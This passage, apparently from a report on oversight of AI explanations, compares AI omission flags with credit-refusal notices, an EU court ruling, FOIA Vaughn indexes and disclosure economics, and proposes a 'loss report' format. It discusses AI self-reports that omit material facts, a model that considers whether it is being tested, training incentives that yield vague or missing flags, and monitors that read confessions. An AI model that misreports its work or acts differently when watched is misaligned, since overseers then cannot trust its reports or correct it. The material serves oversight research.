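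Limited evidence suggests that more specific information works better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which people who received descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail became better at detecting its errors and deciding when to rely on it, in three kinds of task. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they had sources to check or when the explanation visibly contradicted itself.

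Villavicencio and colleagues tested shaded words and step-by-step scores, which were also specific but, like error nodes, showed only where a problem might be. Readers can learn which conclusion to avoid from a description of known failures or a statement that a response curve cannot rank factors. This difference may explain why the second kind of flag helped and the first did not, but nobody has compared them on the same task.

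The experiments also don't show whether recognising an explanation's limits leads people to make better decisions. Xuan and colleagues showed that people can learn to recognise what an explanation doesn't support, but did not test whether their decisions improved. The studies that measured decisions, by Kim and colleagues and by Bo and colleagues, did not test whether people could identify what was missing.

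### Trained overseers and monitoring models

Most of this evidence comes from lay readers, often by design. Xuan and colleagues interviewed only people without formal training in machine learning, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, the clearest examples of trained participants are medical students and management consultants. Both groups used AI for their own tasks and didn't judge whether an AI system's account of its own workings was good enough. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves were experts, but they learned from examples and received no explanations flagged as incomplete.

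Training may not prevent the mistakes that lay readers make. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which data scientists widely misused interpretability tools and had expectations of feature importance that conflicted with how the method works. An experienced loan officer, however, might notice that an explanation omits the applicant's income, which a lay reader could easily miss. The officer might also stop reading a flag if the same one appeared on every application.

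None of these experiments used a monitoring model as the reader. The monitors described earlier, which read translated activations or confessions, did not see the same explanation with and without a flag, so those results don't show what a flag would add. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) cites work on a related question, whether expressions of uncertainty affect language models that grade answers. But grading an answer is a different task from deciding whether an incomplete explanation is good enough to act on.

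That second task would be fairly easy to study. Researchers could take explanations with known omissions, some material and some trivial, and show a monitor each one with and without a flag. A useful flag would make the monitor ask for more information mainly when the omission was material. If the monitor asked equally often when the omission was trivial, the flag would only have made it more suspicious. If it asked less often with the flag than without, it might be treating the admission as a sign of honesty, as some of Todkar's respondents did.

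## Legal rules for short explanations and withheld records

A reader who cannot tell what an explanation leaves out may still have some protection if someone else can compare it with the full record. Lawmakers and judges dealing with credit decisions and government secrecy have accepted that people will often get an incomplete account. They have set rules for what that account must contain and who can examine the full record.

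### The principal reasons for a credit refusal

A US lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give specific reasons and to include the principal ones. Citing internal standards or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

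The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the official commentary on the rule. Its *Comment for 1002.9* sets no required number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually used, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

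To choose reasons from a scoring model, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, then report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Under the commentary, the average can cover either all applicants or only those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

The choice of average can change the explanation considerably. In this illustrative case, the pass mark is 158 points and the applicant scored 113.

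| Factor (illustrative) | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 20 | 34 | 14 | 36 | 16 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 17 | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 20 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Recent credit applications | 8 | 16 | 8 | 15 | 7 |
| Repayment record | 40 | 45 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Income | 30 | 28 | None | 41 | 11 |

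Compared with applicants who barely passed, this person's four largest shortfalls are in debt, residence, time in the job and recent applications. Compared with all applicants, they are in repayment record (the largest), debt, time in the job and income. Both lists are accurate, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to know what kept them from being approved. The commentary does not require the lender to say which group's average it used.

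The notice also does not have to give the points, the pass mark or the number of factors it omits. Nor does it have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the commentary allows "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". That factor is easy to interpret, but the participants who misread Alex's credit explanation show how readily people guess the wrong direction for other factors.

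The Fair Credit Reporting Act may separately require the lender to disclose a credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is among them. These factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision. According to the commentary, disclosing them does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal.

The lender holds the full record. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records, and a 2003 rule from the Federal Reserve Board extended this requirement to certain records of prescreened offers. Lenders must keep those for 25 months so that federal agencies can check for discrimination. An agency that examines a lender's files could discover that the lender's notices were wrong. An applicant has only the notice, and would have little reason to complain about an inaccurate one that sounded plausible.

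The CFPB issued two circulars applying these rules to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that using complex algorithms for credit decisions does not excuse a lender from giving specific, accurate reasons. The second, released in September 2023 (CFPB, 2023), states that lenders cannot tick the nearest reason on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if it does not accurately describe the real one.

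On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed the circulars as withdrawn in June 2026. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawals as not necessarily final. The regulation and its commentary remain, so lenders using AI must still give accurate principal reasons, but they no longer have the regulator's explicit guidance on how this duty applies to a model they cannot easily explain.

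### A right to an explanation in the European Union

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union refers to her as CK in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22). When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and argued that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more.

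There were also clear signs that the information CK received was false. It included a score and showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. An account like this is worse than an incomplete one, because someone who relied on it would look for the cause of the refusal in the wrong place.

A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. So that she could check this, the company would also provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to all of this information.

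The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. By this reasoning, a company could not meet its duty by handing someone a model's weights, even though the weights are a complete record of the model. It also could not refuse to explain a decision by saying the process was too complex.

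*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, states that an explanation should let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. CK might learn, for example, that the operator would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for two more years. That would give her something specific to dispute, but it would not show how much each factor contributed to her actual score.

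The Court didn't adopt the expert's list, but CK could still make some checks herself. The GDPR separately gives her access to her personal data and to the credit profile the company made from them. The company must also explain why the result it gave her differed from the actual one. She could correct a wrong date of birth, or notice that the explanation didn't fit the score. Without other people's results, she would find it much harder to tell whether the company used the rule it described.

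Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. If a company believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

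The Vienna court had also asked whether this independent reader must verify that the company's explanation is accurate. The Court's answer covers only the balancing of interests. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, so an authority could compare the explanation with the full record, but the ruling does not expressly require this. An authority might decide correctly which parts of a formula to keep secret without testing whether the formula produced the score.

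### Listing what the government withholds

US freedom-of-information law has a more detailed method of accounting for withheld material. It comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had requested the Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, citing three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). As evidence, it submitted an official's statement that, in his opinion, the documents were exempt. The statement did not describe their contents, but the trial court relied on it to rule for the government.

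The appeals court sent the case back because Vaughn could not argue about documents he had never seen. A judge could read them in private, but they probably ran to many hundreds of pages, and nobody with an interest in disclosure would be there to point out what the judge had missed.

The procedure also encouraged agencies to withhold too much. Agencies lost little by refusing, and could gain by claiming the broadest exemption over the most material. If there was too much for a court to read, an agency might show the court a few passages that were clearly exempt and persuade it that the rest were too.

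The court therefore required the government to divide large documents into manageable parts, specify which it was withholding, and link each one to a justification. Lawyers call the resulting list a *Vaughn index*. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* explains that it has no fixed format, and describes indexes that courts have accepted. Their entries typically identify the document and its subject, the location of the withheld passage, the exemption and the reason it applies. An illustrative entry might read:

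> Document 14 is a two-page email about renewing the Harbour Road licence, sent on 3 March 2025 by the deputy director of licensing to the agency's chief lawyer. The agency withheld paragraphs 3 and 4 on page 2 under Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations. Those paragraphs recommend whether to renew the licence, which the agency decided on 20 March. They contain no separate facts that the agency could release. The agency released everything else, including the inspection results on page 1.

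This entry gives enough detail for a requester to challenge it without seeing the two paragraphs. For example, a February letter announcing that the agency had renewed the licence would show that the March email was not part of the discussion leading to that decision.

The last part of the entry reflects another duty, which is to release the parts of a document that are not exempt unless they are too closely intertwined with the exempt parts to separate. The Department of Justice's *Vaughn Index*, a collection of case summaries, includes a 2012 case in which the court ordered a new index because it could not tell whether the Federal Communications Commission had withheld entire documents or only portions of them. In a 2011 case, the FBI said it had made "every effort" to release whatever it could separate. The judge found this far too vague, since the index gave no specific information about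 the missing pages and many of the redactions.

### Private inspection and sampling

An index can reveal secrets. In an intelligence case, for example, even the dates and lengths of the records might be useful to an adversary. The agency can then give details to the judge alone, but it must first explain as much as it safely can in public. Judges may also inspect the documents when an index is inadequate, although one appeals court has suggested that inspection is not an acceptable substitute for a proper index.

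Private inspection is the strongest check in the system because an independent person reads the full record, but judges use it selectively. If an agency's statements are detailed enough, courts presume that it made them in good faith, and a requester cannot overcome that presumption with speculation. Courts also defer heavily to agencies on national security. As a result, the index is the closest anyone outside the agency gets to the contents of many withheld documents.

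Some requests cover too many records to list individually. In *Mullen v. U.S. Army Criminal Investigation Command* (2011), the Army had 23,726 pages to account for, and the court allowed it to index a sample. For the investigative files, the sample would include every 84th page. If a selected page belonged to a document released in full, the Army had to index the next withheld or redacted document instead. It also had to justify withholding the whole document containing a selected page, not just that page.

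A fixed sampling interval makes it hard for an agency to choose only its best cases. The 1973 court had warned agencies not to discuss a representative example while ignoring other material they might have to release. In a later tax case, the Internal Revenue Service had to show that its sample was representative before the court would apply its findings to the remaining documents.

Sampling is much better at finding a common fault than a rare one. Suppose an agency withheld all 23,726 pages and indexed every 84th page, about 282 pages in all. If 1% of the pages were wrongly withheld and scattered at random, the sample would have about a 94% chance of including at least one. If only five pages were wrongly withheld, the chance would be about 6%, even though those might be the pages the requester most needed.

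### When every entry sounds the same

The main criticism of Vaughn indexes is that their entries become boilerplate. The Department of Justice's *Nat'l Press Club Journalism Inst. v. ICE* summarises a December 2023 ruling on an index from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The court found that the index contained vague descriptions and repeated stock statements about the documents' deliberative nature. It could not decide whether the agency was entitled to withhold the documents, so it told the agency to revise the index.

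Another appeals court has accepted similar wording for related documents, since there are only so many ways to claim the same exemption. If an agency withholds 40 drafts of one letter for the same reason, 40 different justifications would add nothing. A better test than repetition is whether someone could swap two entries without making either one false. An entry such as "This document contains internal deliberations, and releasing it would harm decision-making" could describe almost any office email, so it gives a requester nothing to dispute.

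Most requesters never receive an index. As FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices* notes, the 1973 ruling does not require agencies to prepare one outside litigation. Foster's *The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions* (2026) argues that many agencies give stock reasons when they first refuse a request and comply fully only if the requester sues. The federal government received about 1.5 million requests in fiscal year 2024, and requesters filed 889 lawsuits in calendar year 2024, about one for every 1,700 requests. Some requesters presumably got everything they wanted, so this ratio exaggerates how rarely people challenge a refusal. Even so, an agency can expect a court to examine very few of its explanations.

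Foster, a government lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes that an agency's first refusal give enough reasons for a reasonable requester to evaluate it. FOIA already requires agencies to give "reasons", which he reads as sufficient reasons. He doubts that agencies will adopt this reading voluntarily or that courts have the authority to require it, and suggests that Congress change the law.

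### What outsiders can check, and how AI differs

The three arrangements give outsiders quite different opportunities to find a mistake.

| Arrangement | What the person can check | Who else may see the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B notice | Whether a named factor might rest on an error in their file | An enforcement agency that examines the lender's records |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Whether their data are correct and the explanation fits their score | An authority or court, if the company claims secrecy |
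| Vaughn index | Whether the stated reason fits the description of each withheld item | A judge who decides to inspect the documents |

Only the Vaughn index shows how much is missing and where. This makes it the most attractive model for AI explanations, but it depends on the material already existing as separate items, which may not be true of an AI system. An agency's documents are separate items with dates, authors and numbered pages, so two officials listing the same file should produce much the same list.

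An agent's log consists of separate actions, and a reasoning trace consists of sentences, so a provider could in principle list the actions or sentences that a summary leaves out. Activations are much harder to itemise. Researchers can group them into features, but when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders, many of the features were different, so an index of features would partly depend on the tool used to find them.

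The choice of units can also determine whether an omission looks important. The bank in the original loan example could list its unnamed factors as five trivial entries or as one decisive entry, and the arithmetic does not make either list the correct one.

Credit notices have a related problem when factors interact. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who has a large debt and has lived at their address for only a short time, but would approve them if either factor were different. A notice that names both factors is accurate, but it doesn't tell the applicant that fixing one would be enough. The methods in the CFPB's commentary compare points for each factor, but here there is no single correct way to divide the refusal between the two.

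Private inspection works for documents because a judge can read them. A judge who ordered a company to hand over a model's activations would receive a huge table of numbers and need an interpretability tool to make sense of it, and the tool's output would be another lossy explanation. An agency official can describe a withheld email accurately because they have read it. When an AI system's explanation omits something, possibly neither the system nor its developer could describe what was omitted.

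## How much weight a flagged explanation deserves

An overseer who cannot find out what an explanation omits still has to decide whether to rely on it. That decision depends partly on who flagged the explanation and whether anyone else can compare it with the full record.

| Case | Main loss | Flag | Who produces the flag | Full record, and who can inspect it | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
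| Attribution graph | Computation that the features fail to reproduce | Measured: error nodes and two scores | The researchers' software | Activations and weights; anyone, if the model is open | Wrong labels don't count as errors |
| Activation translated into text | Confabulated details | Measured: reconstruction score | The reconstructor trained with the verbaliser | Activations; whoever runs the model | Most false details barely change the score |
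| Reasoning summary | Omission | Built-in: a field name or a line of documentation | The provider | Reasoning trace; usually only the provider | Identical for trivial and serious omissions |
| Confession or other self-report | Omission | Judged | The model | Log or trace; the developer, sometimes the customer | A denial is weak evidence that nothing is missing |
| Human label for a machine concept | Concept mismatch | Judged or measured, mostly still proposals | The model or its testers | Activations; whoever runs the model | No test covers cases that people can't label |
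| Credit notice | Omission | Built-in: only "principal" reasons | The lender | The lender's files; an enforcement agency | A false but plausible notice gives no cause to complain |
| Vaughn index | Omission | A list of withheld items | A government official | The documents; a judge who decides to look | Stock entries that would fit any document |

Providers, models, lenders and agencies all write flags about their own explanations. The scores for attribution graphs and translated activations are calculated, so they are harder to soften, but they measure only part of what the explanation loses. A built-in flag can carry almost no information. Credit firms such as FICO generally give at most four reasons, according to *Towards algorithm auditing*, so an applicant can't judge from the length of the list how much it leaves out.

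### Whether approximate explanations are acceptable

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should avoid this problem by using models that people can follow directly. Like Rao, she reasons that a separate, simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader who doesn't know which 10% is wrong has no good reason to trust it in any particular case.

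An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions using different features, so agreement with those predictions isn't enough to show that the explanation is correct. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could imitate the first fairly well by using race. It would then be false to explain, based on the second model, that the first predicts someone's rearrest because they are Black.

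Rudin's best evidence is that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well. Long questionnaires also create more chances for typing errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

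Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. Credit is a good candidate for either rule. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* cites leading scholars who think black boxes are probably no more accurate than interpretable models on the tabular data that most lending models use. If the bank in the loan example printed all eight factors with their points, it would have no omissions to flag.

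The argument is much weaker for a system that writes software or holds a conversation, because no readable model can do those jobs comparably well. Rudin's rule would then allow the black box, and the overseer would again have to rely on approximate explanations. The 90% argument also depends on nobody being able to tell which explanations are wrong, but a good enough flag would identify many of them.

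The philosopher Fleisher replies that scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. Gas particles interact, but the ideal gas law treats them as if they don't. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Leaving them out makes the law simpler and draws attention to what matters. Fleisher thinks explanations of AI can be idealised in the same way.

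Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that makes many small changes to an input, records the model's decisions and fits a simple formula to them. Although the formula works nothing like a neural network, LIME revealed that one image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A developer can recognise that as a fault without a complete account of the network. The Dallas attribution graph also supports Fleisher, since it omitted a great deal but correctly implied what would happen if researchers swapped Texas for California.

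Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that being false does not by itself count against an explanation, but argues that Fleisher has shown only what these methods aim to do. Her counterexample is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, the model overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed the assumption. Sullivan applies a theory of idealisation on which a simplification may distort only things that make no difference to the result.

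One of her proposed tests expresses this as a rule. Let $X$ be all the features a model uses, $b$ the model's decision and $I$ the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Then

$$b(X \setminus Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subseteq I$$

Removing any combination of the supposedly irrelevant factors must leave the decision unchanged. The bank's three-factor explanation fails this test because removing any three of the unnamed factors turns the refusal into an approval. It would have passed a test that removed only one factor at a time.

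Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test to LIME or to SHAP, a similar method. She reports that the best method in one comparison agreed with the model it explained only about 85% of the time. Other researchers produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the most important feature. Both methods may still be useful for finding faults, but neither has as much support as the ideal gas law.

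The weight a flagged explanation deserves also depends on who is reading it. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law breaks down, but a loan applicant doesn't know where a credit explanation does. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* defends explanations that are true "within explicitly acknowledged limits" and confirmed by experiment, which makes stating the limits part of the justification. That defence covers scientific prediction models and excludes generative ones, so it can't simply be extended to a chatbot's account of itself. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) warns against both faithful explanations that nobody can use and appealing ones that are only loosely connected to what the model did.

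Other researchers would put the effort into testing performance. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out their case before disputing it. Medicine has often relied on treatments without understanding why they work. Among the philosophers Buijsman discusses, London argues that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one would leave some patients undiagnosed, and Krishnan argues that auditors can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want experts to certify AI systems by checking their outputs against established knowledge and real results.

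Several of the earlier cases support this view. When a model solves a hard problem without writing anything down, an overseer may be able to check only its answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained an income prediction without mentioning race or marital status, a second test case exposed their influence.

Buijsman objects that an accurate AI system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people decide how to use its output. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, mainly because they stuck to their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with AI help. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

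These results are a serious problem for anyone who judges an AI system only by its accuracy, but they don't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that current explanations usually fall short. He would give AI a supporting role, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system's inner workings.

Performance tests also assume that a system behaves the same way in use as it does when tested. This may not be true of a model that considers whether it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often did. An overseer would learn that a model does this only from some account of its reasoning, even an incomplete one.

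The right standard varies with the decision. Rudin's standard is best for credit scoring, where readable models perform well. Fleisher's suits an engineer looking for a fault, who can test whatever the explanation suggests. Performance testing works best when decisions are frequent and their results are soon known.

### A flag as evidence

Overseers who use approximate explanations can treat a flag like a medical test result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 explanations have a material omission, and the system flags 300 explanations, including 80 of those 100.

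| Illustrative case | Material omission | No material omission | Total | Chance of a material omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 220 | 300 | 27% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 680 | 700 | 2.9% |
| All explanations | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Before seeing whether an explanation has a flag, the overseer should put the chance of a material omission at 10%. A flag raises it to 27%, and the absence of one lowers it to 2.9%. The calculation is easier to adapt to other cases in terms of odds:

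$$\underbrace{\frac{100}{900}}_{\text{odds before}} \times \underbrace{\frac{80/100}{220/900}}_{\text{strength of the flag}} = \underbrace{\frac{80}{220}}_{\text{odds after}}$$

The middle fraction is how often the flag appears when there is a material omission, divided by how often it appears when there isn't. Here it is about 3.3. If the system flagged all 1,000 explanations, the fraction would be 1 and the chance of a material omission would stay at 10%. The chance would also stay at 10% if the system flagged none. A company that prints "this explanation may be incomplete" under every answer therefore gives its customers no evidence about any particular answer, even though the statement is true.

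Most flags in this example are false alarms, but they still help an overseer with limited time. Checking 300 explanations at random would uncover about 30 material omissions, while checking the 300 flagged ones would uncover 80.

A flagged explanation deserves less trust than an unflagged one from the same system. But a system that flags selectively deserves more trust overall than one that never flags, because the absence of a flag is some evidence that nothing is missing. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the system fails to flag an omission. At the rates Rocchia found for GPT-5.6 Sol, a declaration that nothing remains open would lower a 10% chance of a gap only to 7.4%.

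The flags alone are not enough to work out any of these figures. Someone has to compare a sample of explanations with their full records, and repeat the comparison when the system or its users change. If material omissions were ten times rarer, the same flag would indicate only a 3% chance of one.

### Incentives to disclose

The flag's error rates may also change once somebody benefits from the errors. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which one party has information and another must act on what the first chooses to reveal. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this work into two traditions, one begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie, and another in which they can say anything.

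Grossman and Milgrom showed that sceptical readers can force full disclosure. Suppose AI providers have measured how complete their explanations are on a scale from 1 to 5, with each score equally common. Each provider can publish its true score or stay silent, and customers trust a provider according to the score they expect it to have.

1. If every provider stays silent, customers assume the average score, 3. Providers with a 4 or 5 gain by publishing.
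2. Customers now know that a silent provider has at most a 3, so they assume an average of 2. Providers with a 3 publish.
3. The silent ones now have a 1 or a 2, an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 publish.
4. Only providers with a 1 stay silent, and their silence reveals the score.

No law required anyone to publish. The result holds only if customers can check a published score, since otherwise every provider would report a 5.

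Truthful disclosure also depends on customers knowing that the provider has measured its score. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) proves that, in its model, truthful disclosure is no longer stable once readers are unsure what the sender knows. In the example, suppose that half of the providers have never measured their scores. They stay silent because they have nothing to disclose, and their average score is 3. If providers that measured a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, the average among all silent providers is about 2.6. The low-scoring providers therefore get more trust by staying silent than by publishing.

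Even when both conditions hold, readers may not be sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld closely followed how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers didn't treat silence as bad news unless they received repeated feedback.

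Most overseers lack feedback. A loan officer who accepts an incomplete explanation may never learn what it left out. People also can't be suspicious of an omission they haven't noticed, and in the credit-card study described earlier, they usually didn't notice.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when readers can't check a claim, the sender reports only a broad category, and that messages become more informative as the two parties' interests get closer. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describes the extremes, where the sender can reveal everything if the interests are identical and the messages are worthless if they are directly opposed.

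Suppose the seriousness of an omission is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The overseer wants to estimate it accurately, but the AI system earns the most reward when the estimate is 0.1 too low. The overseer can't rely on exact reports, because if the overseer believed them, the system would earn more by understating each one.

The most detailed stable arrangement has just two messages, say "minor" and "major", with the cutoff at 0.7. An overseer who hears "minor" should estimate 0.35, the midpoint between 0 and 0.7, and one who hears "major" should estimate 0.85. At the cutoff, the system does best with an estimate of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages. If the system did best with an estimate 0.25 or more below the truth, even this two-message arrangement would not be stable.

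The loan system's remark that "some smaller factors also played a part" is the kind of message this theory predicts. "Minor" can describe omissions that vary widely in seriousness, while "major" is fairly precise. An admission against the sender's interests therefore deserves more weight than a reassurance, as it did in Rocchia's experiment.

A language model need not reason strategically for any of this to apply. Training reinforces whatever pattern of reporting earns reward, so the scoring rule can have the same effect as a motive. If a model gains a point for each correct flag and loses nothing for a false alarm, the best policy is to flag everything. If it loses $k$ points for a false alarm, flagging pays only when the chance of a material omission exceeds

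$$\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$, the model should flag when that chance is above 50%, and with $k = 0.25$, when it is above 20%. Developers can therefore use $k$ to set how cautious the flags should be, if the grader can check the flags against the full record.

Rewarding short, pleasing explanations probably leads to fewer flags, or to vague ones that sound modest without worrying anybody. A flag takes up space and may lower a user's rating, as it did when readers of the credit-card explanations learned what these couldn't support. This can happen without anyone intending it. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) traces misleading explanations to technical limits, human biases and organisational priorities as well as malice. Leaving flags out of the reward doesn't solve the problem either. When Feng and colleagues did this in their experiments, admission rates varied widely between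 training runs.

OpenAI rewards a model's confessions only for honesty, to try to bring the model's incentives closer to the overseer's. On Crawford and Sobel's theory, that should make the reports more informative. But confessions are still hard to check, and the model may be unable to identify what it has omitted, so an overseer can't follow Grossman and Milgrom in treating silence as an admission.

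That logic works much better for a provider selling reasoning summaries, because the provider has the full traces and could have an independent party measure what the summaries omit. A large customer could reasonably assume the worst about any provider that declined, and could tell providers this before signing a contract.

### When to accept, question, inspect or refuse

These pieces can be combined into a rule for the overseer. Let $p$ be the chance of a material omission, given the flag or its absence. Let $L$ be the harm from acting on a misleading explanation, after subtracting whatever the overseer could later put right. If a check costs $c$ and finds a share $r$ of material omissions, it is worth making when

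$$r\,p\,L > c$$

Suppose that checking the full record costs $50 and always finds the omission. With the earlier probabilities of 27% and 2.9%, the overseer should do the following:

| Harm if the explanation misleads | What to check |
|---|---|
| Below about $190 | Nothing |
| From about $190 to $1,750 | Only flagged explanations |
| Above $1,750 | Every explanation |

The flag changes the overseer's decision only when the stakes are moderate. When the stakes are high enough, even a 2.9% chance of a material omission justifies checking the full record, so overseers should check it for unflagged explanations too.

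Asking the system a further question is cheaper but less reliable. If a question costs $1 and uncovers 30% of material omissions, it is worth asking about a flagged explanation once the potential harm exceeds $12.50. Questions work best for gaps the model can find in the material available to it, such as the missing query results that GPT-5.5 identified when asked. They are a poor way to discover an influence the model can't detect.

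After the best available check, some chance $p'$ of a material omission remains. If acting brings a benefit $B$ compared with the alternative, the overseer should refuse to act when

$$p'L > B$$

An AI agent might propose deleting an old customer database to save $2,000 in storage costs, explaining that no current program uses the data and not flagging the explanation as incomplete or approximate. Losing data that the company still needed would cost $1 million. Even if the chance of that is only 2.9%, the expected loss is about $29,000, so the company should refuse if nobody can inspect the agent's log. If the company first makes a backup that it could restore for $5,000, the expected loss falls to about $140 and deletion makes sense. Making an action reversible can be much cheaper than improving the explanation for it.

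Overseers will rarely have figures this exact, but the same reasoning supports a rougher rule. A flag counts as checkable here if someone independent can compare it with the full record often enough to know its error rates.

| If the explanation misleads, the harm is | Flag is checkable | Flag is not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or easy to undo | Accept | Accept |
| Serious but reversible | Accept if unflagged; question further if flagged | Question further either way, and demand the full record if the answers don't settle the matter |
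| Serious and irreversible | Demand the full record either way | Demand the full record, and refuse to act if nobody independent can inspect it |

A refused loan usually belongs in the middle row, because the bank can reconsider it. But if the bank makes thousands of such decisions, replacing the system with an equally accurate readable model may take less work than checking its explanation every time.

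A doctor who can't verify an AI system's reason for recommending a drug dose can refuse to act on it and give the usual dose instead. But delay or the usual dose may also harm the patient, and $B$ has to include that harm. If the system has done better than the alternative in tests on similar patients, the doctor may be right to follow its recommendation while giving its explanation no weight.

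## A report format that lets others check the loss

Few AI explanations carry a flag that someone independent can check. A company could change this by attaching a short structured report to each explanation and keeping the material an auditor would need to test it. The seven cases suggest what this *loss report* should contain. The format is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole.

| Field | What it contains | Problem it addresses |
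|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision that the explanation can support, and any that it can't | People used credit explanations to answer questions these couldn't answer |
| Full record | What the explanation came from, where it is and who can open it | Customers can't open the reasoning behind a summary |
| Compressor | The person, model or program that shortened the record | A different model from the one that reasoned may write the summary |
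| Categories left out | The kind and number of omitted items, with a reason for each kind | A remark about "smaller factors" could cover anything |
| Poorly fitting terms | Each approximate term and the conditions in which it fails | "Diamond secure" failed when the camera missed the theft |
| Fidelity measure | The score, and the losses it can't detect | False details barely changed an NLA's reconstruction score |
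| Most consequential omission | The omitted fact most likely to change the decision, or where the writer looked for one | The bank's three factors implied approval when the system had refused |

The list of omitted categories is partly based on the Vaughn index. The most important omission should appear beside the explanation, where a busy overseer will see it. The rest can go on a second page for anyone who wants to check.

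Software can record where the full record is, what compressed it and how it scored. The other fields need judgement. A model that only fills in the form may add nothing, as in Rocchia's experiment, but asking it directly can reveal a gap. A company should therefore ask about omissions in a separate step, with specific questions such as "Which checks did not finish?" It could also ask a second model that has the log but did not write the explanation.

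### Sealing the record before anyone explains it

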